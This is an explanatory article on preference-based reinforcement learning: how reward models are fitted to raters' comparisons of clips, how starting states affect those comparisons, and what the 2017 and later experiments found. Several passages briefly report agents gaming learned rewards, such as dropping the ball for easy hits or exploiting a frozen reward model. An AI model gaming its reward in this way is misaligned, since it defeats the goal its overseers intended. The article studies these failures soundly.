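# Segment and trajectory comparisons in preference-based reinforcement learning

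## How a reward is learned from compared clips

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an artificial agent on tasks for which nobody can write down a good numerical score. A person compares two examples of the agent's behaviour and says which is better, and a program turns many such answers into a training signal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. The better-known name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) came later and at first meant much the same thing. Researchers now tend to use it more broadly, for learning from corrections, ratings and written comments as well as comparisons, and the public knows it mainly as a stage in training chatbots.

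In the version that spread with deep learning from 2017 on, raters compare two video clips, each a second or two long, that usually begin in different situations. One clip may start with a robot already walking, the other with a robot already falling. The rater's answer may then reflect the starting situation as much as the robot's behavior, which makes these comparisons harder to interpret than they look.

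### Agent, reward and segment

In a simulation where a two-legged robot learns to walk to the right, the robot's controller is the *agent*. The robot's *state* at each moment consists of the angles and speeds of its joints, its height, and its lean. The agent chooses an *action*, here a set of turning forces at the joints, and the physics simulator computes the next state. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and in current work it is nearly always a neural network. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in a run from beginning to end.

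Ordinary reinforcement learning also needs a *reward*, a number for every step. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over a run. The hard part is choosing the numbers. If a designer rewards the robot for speed to the right, a robot that throws itself forward may collect a good deal of reward before it hits the ground. The designer then adds a bonus for staying upright and has to decide how much it should count relative to speed. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists such trade-offs among the main problems of reward design, along with rewards that the agent can get without doing the job. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt may cover the dirt up.

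Most people can tell a good walk from a bad one when they see it, and that is all they need to compare clips of a walking robot. The robot could learn from demonstrations instead, but few people could operate a dozen joints of an unfamiliar body well enough to show it how to walk.

What the person compares is usually a *segment*, a stretch of consecutive steps cut from a trajectory. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper that brought the approach into deep learning, define it as a sequence of $k$ observations and actions,

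$$\sigma = \big((o_0,a_0),(o_1,a_1),\ldots,(o_{k-1},a_{k-1})\big),$$

where an observation is whatever part of the state the agent can sense. The number $k$ is the *segment length*, and the state in which the segment opens is its *starting state*. The *clip* is the video of the segment, and the *rater* is the person who watches it. In many experiments a program that knows the true reward takes the person's place, and such a program is a *simulated rater*.

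### The training loop

The robot's policy is random at the start, so the robot thrashes about on the floor. The program records these runs and cuts segments out of them. In their robot experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of all comparisons at this stage.

Next the program has to choose which pairs to show a person. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers. The program drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, used each model to predict the rater's choice, and kept the pairs on which the predictions differed most. They call this a crude approximation to asking the most informative question, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

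The rater then sees two clips. For the walking robot, the written instructions were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moves to the right, and to use the height of its centre as a tie-breaker. The rater can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program discards "can't tell" answers. Answers took three to five seconds on average.

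The program fits a *reward model* to the accumulated answers. This is a neural network that takes one step of behaviour as input and outputs one number. The policy then trains on those numbers as it would on a reward from the environment. Because the numbers change as new answers arrive, Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly towards actions that did well and cope reasonably well with a changing reward.

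As the policy improves, the robot starts to stand up, take steps and fall in new ways, reaching states that no early clip showed. A reward model trained only on clips of thrashing gives unreliable predictions for these states, and a policy trained hard on those predictions can settle into strange behaviour. The program therefore keeps sending the rater new pairs of clips from the latest runs, though at a decreasing rate. Acting, rating and fitting all run at the same time, without pausing for one another.

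The reward model mainly saves labour. This kind of training uses hundreds or thousands of hours of the agent's experience, too much for people to score in full. With a reward model, people judged less than one per cent of what the agent did, and the model scored the rest. Kaufmann and colleagues add that separating reward learning from policy training lets researchers use ordinary supervised learning for the reward and test the reward model separately from the policy. Wirth and colleagues also describe alternatives, including methods that learn a policy directly from people's answers and methods that learn only to predict which of two behaviours a person would prefer.

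Comparing stretches of behaviour needs far fewer answers than judging single actions. But Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that each answer may take the rater more time and thought, because they have to watch two stretches and decide between them.

### From answers to numbers

The rater gives one answer about a whole clip, and the reward model has to give a number for each step. A simple assumption connects the two. Add up the model's rewards over the steps of a segment to get its *partial return*, and suppose that the rater tends to choose the clip with the larger one. If $\hat r$ is the reward model, the probability that the rater prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is

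$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to determine the odds that one beats the other. Dividing the numerator and denominator by the numerator gives the probability as $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, the logistic function of the difference $\Delta$ between the two partial returns, so the probability depends only on that difference.

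Suppose the reward model gives the first clip a partial return of 3 and the second a partial return of 1. The difference is 2, so the predicted probability that the rater picks the first clip is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. If the partial returns were equal, the probability would be 0.5.

Fitting the model means making the observed answers as probable as possible. The program minimises the cross-entropy loss

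$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big],$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first clip of a pair, and $y$ records the answer: 1 if the rater chose the first clip, 0 if the second, and $\tfrac12$ for a tie. In the example, a rater who picks the first clip adds $-\log 0.88 \approx 0.13$ to the loss. A rater who picks the second adds $-\log 0.12 \approx 2.13$, and the model has to change a good deal more.

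When the rater picks the first clip, the loss pushes up the reward of every step in that clip and pushes down the reward of every step in the other, all with the same force, 0.12. If the rater picks the second clip, the surprising answer, the directions reverse and the force is 0.88. A single comparison therefore can't show which moments in a clip led the rater to prefer it. If the robot in the preferred clip happened to be upright at the start, the reward for being upright rises along with the reward for the stride that followed. The network can separate the two only over many comparisons, in which upright robots sometimes lose and good strides appear in otherwise different clips.

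People sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is clearly better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is a coin flip. This assumption lowers the 0.88 to 0.84 and caps every prediction at 0.95. Adding a constant to the reward at every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the answers cannot determine that constant. The program therefore shifts the rewards so that they average zero.

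A *preference model* is an assumption about what raters compare and how that determines the probability of each answer. This one assumes that raters add up the reward they see in each clip, ignoring when it came in the clip and what is likely to happen after the clip ends. Other researchers have since proposed alternatives.

### What the rater compares

The loop above does not specify what to show the rater. Researchers had tried two other options before 2017, and both avoid much of the trouble with starting states.

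*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review of the field, sorts preferences into those over actions, states and trajectories, and finds that trajectory preferences are the most common. An action comparison asks which of two moves is better in a given state. To answer with the long run in mind, a rater has to know how each move would turn out. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) describes a setting where this comparison is natural, in which a recommendation system shows a user two items and records which one the user picks. For a walking robot, hardly anyone could say which of two sets of joint forces is better. People need to watch some behaviour unfold, and methods differ in how much of it they show and where it begins.

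**Whole trajectories.** *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) presents a method for training robots without a simulator. The method was meant for swarms of small, cheap robots, which take a lot of resources to simulate and differ from one another in ways that a simulator misses. A robot performs a candidate policy from start to finish, and an expert ranks the performance against earlier ones. The program uses the rankings to estimate how good any policy is, and the robot uses the estimate to search for its next candidate.

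The estimate looks a lot like an early reward model. The program groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters, describes each run by the fraction of time $\mu_i$ it spent in cluster $i$, and scores the run as

$$J = \sum_i w_i\,\mu_i .$$

Since the $\mu_i$ are fractions of the steps, this amounts to giving each step a weight based on its cluster and averaging the weights over the run. The program chooses the weights so that preferred runs score higher by a fixed margin wherever possible. In a simulated maze, the robot needed about 39 demonstrations to find the goal, compared with about 140 when the search used only the expert's rankings, with no learned estimate.

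A follow-up, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), aimed to reduce the number of answers needed from the expert, who compares each new run only with the best one so far. To choose the next run, the program considers the weightings that fit the answers already given. It then looks for the candidate that would give the best outcome on average after the expert picks the better of that candidate and the current best. On two small problems, dosing a simulated cancer patient and driving an underpowered car out of a valley, about 15 comparisons were enough to match a rival method that learned from an expert's demonstration.

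Comparing whole trajectories requires only that the environment can restart from the beginning. The situations compared are also fairly even, because the runs usually start in the same place. For runs that don't, the 2011 paper names the robot's initial location as a source of noise and suggests leaving the opening steps out of the description. The rater, however, must watch one or two long runs and reduce them to a single answer. Both papers end by noting that the expert may really like or dislike only a fragment of the run.

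**Short segments from a common state.** In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli also argued that the earlier scheme requires runs long enough to show how often a policy visits each kind of state, and that the expert has to weigh those frequencies. They proposed putting the system in some state, running two different policies from there for a fixed number of steps, and having the expert choose the snippet closer to the desired behaviour. The walking robot, for example, could start in mid-stride with a slight lean. Because both policies start from the same state, any difference between the snippets comes from the policies or from chance.

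Wilson and colleagues did not learn a reward at all. They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and judges each snippet by its distance $d$ from what that policy would have done from the same state. The probability of preferring snippet 1 is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d_2 - d_1}{\sigma_r}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma_r$ sets how often the expert errs. The program works backwards from the answers to the target policy. On the valley-car problem, 50 queries that the program had picked for their effect on its beliefs did as well as more than 500 random ones.

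Starting both snippets from the same state makes the comparison fair, but it requires a simulator that can start from any state and a way to choose states that make the comparison informative. In the bicycle task used by Wilson and colleagues, the bicycle is already falling in most states and no policy can save it, so two snippets from such a state look nearly the same however different the policies are. They had to restrict the starting states to those where the bicycle was close to balanced.

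**Short segments from any point in a run.** Christiano and colleagues also used short segments, but did not require both to start from the same state. Their program cuts the segments from runs the agent has already made, so the environment only has to run forward. The clips are short, but the rater may see the robot in full stride in one and getting up from a fall in the other, and must either allow for the difference in circumstances or ignore it.

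| Work | Where the two runs start | Length of each run | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 (maze) | The same place in the maze | 2,000 steps | A programmed rule |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | The same initial state | 12 steps (cancer), up to 1,000 (car) | A programmed rule |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | A common state that the program picks | 10 to 300 steps | A simulated expert |
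| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 (robots) | Whatever states the agent had reached | 15 to 60 steps | People, and a simulated rater for comparison |

The last column is a reason for caution about the older results. They show that the algorithms can learn from correct or mildly noisy answers, but they provide very little evidence about whether people find whole runs tiring or snippets easy, which was part of the dispute between the two camps.

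### Why deep learning took the third kind

Short clips are used largely because raters can compare more of them in the same time. The two methods of Akrour and colleagues, *APRIL* and its successor, fitted a linear score and could manage with a few dozen answers. A neural network that has to learn from raw observations what matters needs hundreds or thousands, so the time per answer limits what is practical. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they gathered roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues did, in less than ten times the human hours. By that estimate, comparing short clips took less than a tenth as long as comparing full runs.

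Christiano and colleagues' tasks also had no natural "whole trajectory" to show. In many simulated tasks, a run stops when the robot falls over, so the agent can learn from the stop that falling is bad. The researchers removed such endings to make sure that the agent learned only from the raters. In the Atari video games they also used, play became one continuous run.

The compared clips start from different states because the method doesn't assume that the experimenter can put the system into a chosen state, which is often impossible with a physical robot. Christiano and colleagues also doubted that sensible starting states could be found in tasks as complex as theirs. A robot with many joints has an enormous number of conceivable postures. It would never get into nearly all of them, and good walking involves only a small fraction of the rest, so a comparison that started from a random posture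 would most likely be about a situation that never occurs.

This second argument is weaker than the first because it applies only to states drawn at random, and they don't have to be drawn that way. Where a simulator can save and restore its state, the program could return to a moment the robot reached and run two policies from there. This would keep the fairness of a common start and stay within the states that matter. It would require extra simulation and someone to build it, whereas segments from ordinary training runs require neither.

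Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that different starting states make the answers harder to interpret, but say their algorithm overcomes this even when raters do not know how it works. Their evidence is that the agents learned most of the tasks. They tested the method without several of its parts, including the ensemble, the fresh queries and the multi-step clips, but did not run the same training with pairs that share a starting state. Their results show that the mixed comparisons were good enough for those tasks, but not how much information was lost by mixing starting states.

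## The 2017 Atari and MuJoCo experiments and what followed

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on tasks that already had a reward. They hid the reward from the agent during training and used it afterwards to measure how well the agent had done. Eight of the tasks came from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and ranged from balancing a pole to making a four-legged robot run. The other seven were Atari games.

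To hide the reward, the researchers blacked out the score in the Atari games and also covered the speedometer in the racing game Enduro. They also dropped the robots' penalty for large joint forces, because a person watching a video can't see forces.

Raters gave 700 answers for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. The clips lasted 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for the games, and each task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. Nearly all the raters were contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm, though one author rated two of the robot tasks because time was short. For comparison, the researchers repeated the training with a simulated rater that always picked the clip with more true reward, and ran ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

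### Results by task

On all eight robot tasks, 700 answers were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning, although training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated answers, the agents did slightly better than agents that received the true reward. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" suggests that the learned reward may have been easier to learn from because it also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward.

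Human answers were mostly a little less useful than simulated ones, ranging from half as useful to equally useful depending on the task. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, on which human answers did much better. The instructions had asked raters to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which turned out to help. The hand-written reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but a cruder one.

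The Atari games were harder than the MuJoCo tasks. With 3,300 simulated answers, the agent matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and on BeamRider, a shooting game. It got close more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert. It never caught up on Space Invaders or Breakout, though it often cleared the first level of Space Invaders and scored 20 points on Breakout, or 50 with enough answers.

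On most games, agents trained on 5,500 human answers did about as well as agents trained on 5,500 simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as agents trained on 3,300 simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: raters made mistakes, contractors working on the same run disagreed, and they worked at an uneven pace. An uneven pace can hurt training because answers given in a short burst cover only what the agent was doing at the time.

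In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and changes their colour. The agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, where the player has to overtake other cars, the agent learned better from human answers than from the game's own reward. An agent that starts by acting at random almost never overtakes a car, so it had little to learn from the game's reward or the simulated rater. But human raters tended to prefer any clip in which the agent made progress towards passing a car.

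Rewarding steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself is called *reward shaping*, and it explains the human advantage on both Ant and Enduro. But on Enduro the advantage also depended on the learning algorithm, because the human raters of 2017 were making up for one that explored the game badly. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, repeated the training with a simulated rater and a different algorithm, deep Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action. Their agent scored about 1,600 on Enduro, while the 2017 agent had scored zero with simulated answers.

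Christiano and colleagues also taught three behaviours that had no reward to compare against, and served as the raters themselves. Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to do backflips, land upright and repeat, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro driver learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. The evidence for these results is a set of videos, but the method is meant for cases like these, since it is far from obvious how to write a reward for a backflip.

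"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimates that 5,000 human answers took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for computing. It concludes that reducing the number of answers further would bring diminishing returns, but much of the later research tried to do so.

### What each part contributed

The program puts the outputs of its three reward models on the same scale and averages them. It then shows the rater the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differ most. Suppose the three models give the left clip a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of being picked. Whatever the rater answers, at least one model will need a large correction. If all three predictions are 0.5, the method gives the pair low priority, even though none of the models can predict the answer.

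The other important part is asking throughout training. In the Atari runs the first 500 questions showed clips of random play. After that, the rate of questions fell roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{5}{T+5},$$

where $T$ is the number of frames played so far, in millions. The rate had halved after 5 million frames and was down to a tenth after 45 million. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 answers, so that old clips of bad play did not drown out newer ones.

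The researchers removed or changed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. They used a simulated rater throughout, with five runs per robot task and three per game. Choosing pairs at random instead of by disagreement worked better on some tasks. Cutting the robot clips down to single frames gave much worse results for the same number of answers.

When raters made all their comparisons at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to try to win any, and the two paddles returned the ball to each other in the same pattern indefinitely. This probably happened because an untrained player loses many points and wins few, so a reward model trained only on such play can learn that missing the ball is bad without learning much about scoring. Raters could have corrected this if they had seen the endless rallies, but they were no longer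 being asked for comparisons.

In another test, the simulated rater reported the total reward in each clip instead of comparing two clips, and the reward model learned to predict that total. On the robots this did much worse than comparisons, even though a number carries more information than a choice between two clips. Rewards there vary a great deal in size, and the authors think this makes exact totals harder to fit than comparisons, which only require the model to put the clips in the right order. On Atari they reduced each reward to little more than its sign, which removed the problem, and neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

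No people took part in this test, so it does not show that they would have been worse at giving scores. The researchers used comparisons mainly because of a separate finding that people gave much more consistent comparisons than scores.

### Did different starting states matter?

Only the runs with human raters can support the claim that the method overcomes the difficulty of different starting states, and most of the experiments used simulated raters instead.

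The simulated rater adds up the true reward in each clip and picks the clip with the larger total, which matches the assumption used to train the reward model. Suppose one clip shows a robot that is already running, and the other shows a robot that starts on its back and struggles to its feet. The simulated rater picks the runner, and the reward model correctly learns that running earns more than lying down. A person might pick the second clip because getting up is more impressive. Training on that answer would teach the reward model that lying on the floor and getting up earns more than running. Simulated raters never choose this way, so success with them does not show that the method can handle such choices.

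Agents trained on the contractors' answers learned most of the six robot tasks and seven games, which is evidence that people's judgments about mismatched clips are usable. But each task had only one human run, so a lucky or unlucky run could look like a difference between raters. On Hopper, for example, progress was irregular because a contractor had departed from the usual schedule.

The gap between human and simulated raters gives a rough idea of how much harm the confusion over starting states did. Both judged pairs with mixed starting states, and on the robot tasks a human answer was at least half as useful as a simulated one. The gap includes any loss from how people handled the starting states, along with ordinary mistakes. However, helpful hints such as the one on Ant can hide a loss, so the gap is not a firm upper limit.

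Comparing segments with different starts may have another disadvantage, which the gap between the two kinds of rater doesn't reflect because it affects both. When one robot is running and the other is on its back, the answer is easy to predict and gives little information about which of two strides is better. Pairs with a common start might have needed fewer answers to teach the same behaviour, or they might have needed more. Only training on both kinds of pair, with the same number of answers, would show which kind teaches it better.

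The robot tasks were also fairly easy to judge from clips with different starting states, because their rewards depend on positions, distances and speeds, which a rater can see in almost any clip without knowing what came before. Mixed starting states could do more harm on tasks where the history matters.

### Demonstrations, exploration and recorded data

Early clips are a weak point of the method because the rater has nothing useful to compare if the agent only thrashes about. Ibarz and colleagues, who included three of the 2017 authors, added demonstrations to address this. An expert game tester played three to nine episodes of each of nine Atari games, and the agent learned to imitate this play before the comparisons began. Raters judged up to 6,800 pairs of clips per game.

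Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are rare and hard to find, the agent learned nothing from comparisons without demonstrations. Most pairs of clips from such games contain no reward, so the simulated rater can only label them as ties.

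Most of these runs also used a simulated rater, but Ibarz and colleagues hired contractors for some, again with one run per condition. This time, human answers did clearly worse than simulated ones in Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge, and better only in BeamRider. In Pong and Breakout, the rater cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rater punished deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. Together with those from Ant and Enduro, these results suggest that shaping by raters helps when it happens to favor the real goal, which it cannot be relied on to do.

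Ibarz and colleagues also tested more strictly whether preferences need to be collected throughout training. They took the reward model from their most successful run on each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The frozen model never helped significantly. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did far worse than the original because it found behaviour that the model rewarded and the game did not. Either the original agent had not been exploiting these errors in the model when its training ended, or new preference labels had corrected them as they appeared.

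*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) made two main changes so that the agent would learn more from its experience and need fewer human answers. First, the agent explores on its own before anyone rates it. It earns an artificial reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, measured by the distance to the $k$-th nearest one, so the first clips show more than random twitching. Second, the program keeps all of the agent's past experience and recalculates the rewards for it each time the reward model changes. The policy-gradient algorithms used in 2017 discarded old experience.

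With 1,400 simulated answers, agents trained by Lee and colleagues matched ordinary reinforcement learning on three walking and running tasks. An updated version of the 2017 method, given 2,100 answers, could not match the same algorithm trained on the true reward. Robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection needed more answers, from 2,500 for tasks such as closing a drawer to 50,000 for the hardest. The researchers averaged every result over ten runs, which is practical only with a simulated rater.

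In the Meta-World experiments, the robot's starting position and goal also changed at random between attempts, so two clips could differ in both. A simulated rater can still compare such clips because it has access to the reward for each goal.

The authors served as the human raters and watched one-second clips for at most an hour. Hopper learned a backflip from 50 answers, compared with 900 in 2017. In another test, a robot trained on the hand-written reward got the top score while walking on one leg, and 200 human answers taught it to use both. These demonstrations show that a well-chosen task can need very little feedback. They are weaker evidence of what an outsider could teach with 50 answers, because the raters had designed the system and the paper gives no failure rates for the human runs.

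It remains uncertain whether selecting pairs works better than drawing them at random. Ibarz and colleagues went back to random pairs because selecting them by disagreement between reward models gave no improvement. Lee and colleagues favored pairs that the reward model rated close to fifty-fifty. Both methods helped on a four-legged robot, but neither helped on two simpler ones. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares selected with random pairs on 12 tasks, and its new method did much worse with selected pairs on two of them. A reward model's uncertainty seems to be an unreliable guide to which comparisons would help it.

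*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) instead takes its clips from a fixed collection of recorded runs. The agents learn from this collection and never act during training. A person compares pairs of segments drawn at random from the recordings, and the reward model then labels the whole collection. Other researchers can download the recordings and the answers to test a new algorithm without asking people for more comparisons.

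Kim and colleagues collected between 100 and 1,000 answers for each of the twelve datasets in their main comparison, 4,600 in all. Ten minutes was enough for most datasets, and the others took one to two hours. The authors did all the rating themselves because, they argued, control tasks need experts and crowd workers can be careless. Some of the recordings come from a partly trained agent's entire training history, so a random pair can include both clumsy early movement and competent walking.

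### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Recent work largely follows these routines. Bai, Zhao and colleagues proposed a method in *STAR* (2025) that keeps the reward model from becoming too confident about a small number of answers. For agents that learn by acting, they used a simulated rater and five runs per task. For agents that learn from recordings, they reused the answers of Kim and colleagues. They asked people directly only for a final demonstration, which used 50 human answers for each of four new skills, including the backflip.

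| Work | Comparisons per task | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | 700 | Contractors; an author on two tasks |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 5,500 | Contractors |
| Ibarz and colleagues, Atari | 1,133 to 6,800 | Mostly a simulated rater; some contractors |
| Lee and colleagues, standard tasks | 400 to 50,000 | A simulated rater |
| Lee and colleagues, new behaviours | 50 to 200 | The authors |
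| Kim and colleagues, recorded runs | 100 to 1,000 | The authors |
| Bai and colleagues, robots that learn by acting | 100 to 4,000 | A simulated rater |
| Bai and colleagues, new skills | 50 | People |

Later papers have repeatedly reused the 2023 answers. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, used them for several tasks and flipped a fifth of the answers at random to imitate careless raters. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines them with new answers from four people outside robotics. Over seven datasets, its method averaged 78.6 with simulated answers and 75.5 with human ones, although on one walking dataset the score fell from 108 to 91. Reusing the answers makes algorithms easy to compare, but it also means that several apparently separate tests with "real human preferences"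 depend on the judgement of the same few experts.

Other recent work relies mainly on simulated answers. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) generate them with a program that uses expert measures, such as the true reward or the long-run value of each action. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* also uses only simulated raters in its main experiments, but its appendix includes a test on existing crowd-sourced answers.

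Simulated raters can be more elaborate than the one from 2017. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), each simulated user weighs three features of the behaviour differently, marks 50-step segments as good or bad, and sometimes makes mistakes. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), the simulated rater's answer depends on which of two policies produced the segment. One policy handles the larger of two cubes, which is the correct behaviour, and the other handles the smaller.

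*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses simulated raters that compare whole trajectories. It argues that the usual simulated rater, which adds up rewards over short segments, gives answers that don't match human judgements. People's answers about segments fit *regret* better, meaning the expected reward lost by not taking the best possible actions. If that is right, many published results measure how well an algorithm learns from a rater that judges segments differently from a person.

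Other researchers get the feedback from a vision-language model, an AI model that takes both images and text. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) both do this for simulated robot arms. In the second paper, five answers per round were too few, while 20 worked about as well as 40.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compares methods by minutes of human time, because counting answers can mislead when some kinds take longer than others. Comparing clips took longer per question than giving simple labels, but after 20 minutes the agents that learned from comparisons were considerably better.

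A few recent designs again use common starting states. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a person compares two clips with the same start, goal and obstacles, and records the reasons for the choice.

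## What a rater judges when two clips start in different situations

*Comparability* is the degree to which the difference between two clips reflects the agent's behavior rather than the situations it started in. Two clips that start in the same state are highly comparable. Comparability is low if the robot starts one clip in full stride and the other on its back.

Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and added, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." For the Atari games, they also wrote, "Don't worry about how the agent got into the situation it is in". Raters were to give an agent no credit for having more lives left or being on a later level. They were to treat a clip that opened just after the agent had died as average play, but one that showed the death as definitely bad.

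Raters therefore had to ignore what happened before the clip. But the instructions did not mention the advantage that a good starting position gives during the clip, and the rules for some robots rewarded that advantage. The rule for Ant put standing upright first, so a robot that starts upright and stays where it is beats one that starts on its back and nearly rights itself. The rule for Reacher, a robot arm with a target to touch, was to stay as close to the target as possible, which favours an arm that starts beside it.

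Such answers are not mistakes if the training program is designed for them. The standard program is built on the assumption that raters add up reward, and an upright robot earns reward at every step, however it came to be upright. Problems arise when raters judge one quantity and the program fits another, so it matters what people actually compare. Researchers have proposed several candidates.

### The candidate quantities

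The candidates differ mainly in how they use *state value*, $V^*(s)$, the total reward an agent can expect from state $s$ onward if it acts as well as possible. If each step gives a reward of −1 and the goal is ten steps away, the state value is −10.

Take a segment of $k$ steps that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_k$ and earns the reward $r_t$ at step $t$. Its partial return leaves state values out altogether:

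$$\text{partial return} = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r_t .$$

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue that a person who watches a clip also thinks about what will happen next. Someone who compares two stretches of a chess game looks at the final positions and imagines how the games will go on. Their proposal is the *bootstrapped return*, which adds the value of the state in which the clip ends:

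$$\text{bootstrapped return} = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r_t + V(s_k).$$

Here $V$ has no star because it stands for the rater's own estimate of the future, which may be wrong.

A rater could also allow for how good the situation was at the start. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, define the *change in expected return*, which subtracts the value of the starting state:

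$$\text{change in expected return} = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r_t + V^*(s_k) - V^*(s_0).$$

The remaining candidate is regret, which Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, introduced as a model of what raters compare. It looks at each decision separately. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. The regret of a single action is the difference between the best the agent could have expected and what it can expect after that action, and the regret of a segment is the sum:

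$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

A segment of perfect decisions has a regret of 0, and any mistake makes the regret positive.

In a deterministic task, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for the step plus the value of the next state. When regret is summed over the steps, the values of the intermediate states cancel, leaving the value of the starting state minus the partial return and minus the value of the end state. Regret in such tasks is therefore the negative of the change in expected return, so the two give the same predictions.

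Each candidate can take the place of partial return in the Bradley-Terry formula, with regret counting against a clip.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has to reach a goal and receives a reward of −1 for each step. Clip A starts 10 steps from the goal, and the agent moves 3 steps closer. Clip B starts 3 steps from the goal, and the agent moves 3 steps farther away.

Both clips last three steps and have a partial return of −3, so a rater who adds up rewards has no reason to prefer either. The agent in clip A made no mistakes, so its regret is 0. Each step in clip B wasted two moves, the step itself and the one needed to undo it, for a regret of 6. Clip A ends 7 steps from the goal, so its bootstrapped return is −3 − 7 = −10. Clip B's is slightly higher, at −3 − 6 = −9, because the agent ends 6 steps from the goal despite its mistakes.

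| Quantity | Clip A | Clip B | Chance that the rater picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −3 | 50% |
| Bootstrapped return | −10 | −9 | 27% |
| Change in expected return | 0 | −6 | 99.8% |
| Regret (lower is better) | 0 | 6 | 99.8% |

The gap between 27 and 99.8 per cent comes entirely from the starting states. Rearranging the formula for regret in a task without chance gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r_t + V^*(s_k) = V^*(s_0) - \text{regret}.$$

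The left side of the equation is the bootstrapped return, calculated with correct values. The right side splits it into the value of the starting situation and the regret, which is the value the agent lost through its actions. Clip A starts 7 points behind clip B because its goal is 7 steps farther away, but its agent then loses 6 fewer points through its actions, which leaves the one-point deficit in the table. The split also allows a more precise definition of comparability, in which a pair is comparable to the extent that the difference between the clips comes from their regrets rather than their starting values.

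### What a common start removes

If two clips start in the same state, the term $V^*(s_0)$ is the same for both and cancels out of the difference. For example, clip C starts 10 steps from the goal, like clip A, but moves 3 steps farther away. It has a regret of 6 and a bootstrapped return of −3 − 13 = −16, so clip A leads clip C by 6 on both measures. A rater who subtracts the starting value and a rater who ignores it would give the same answers.

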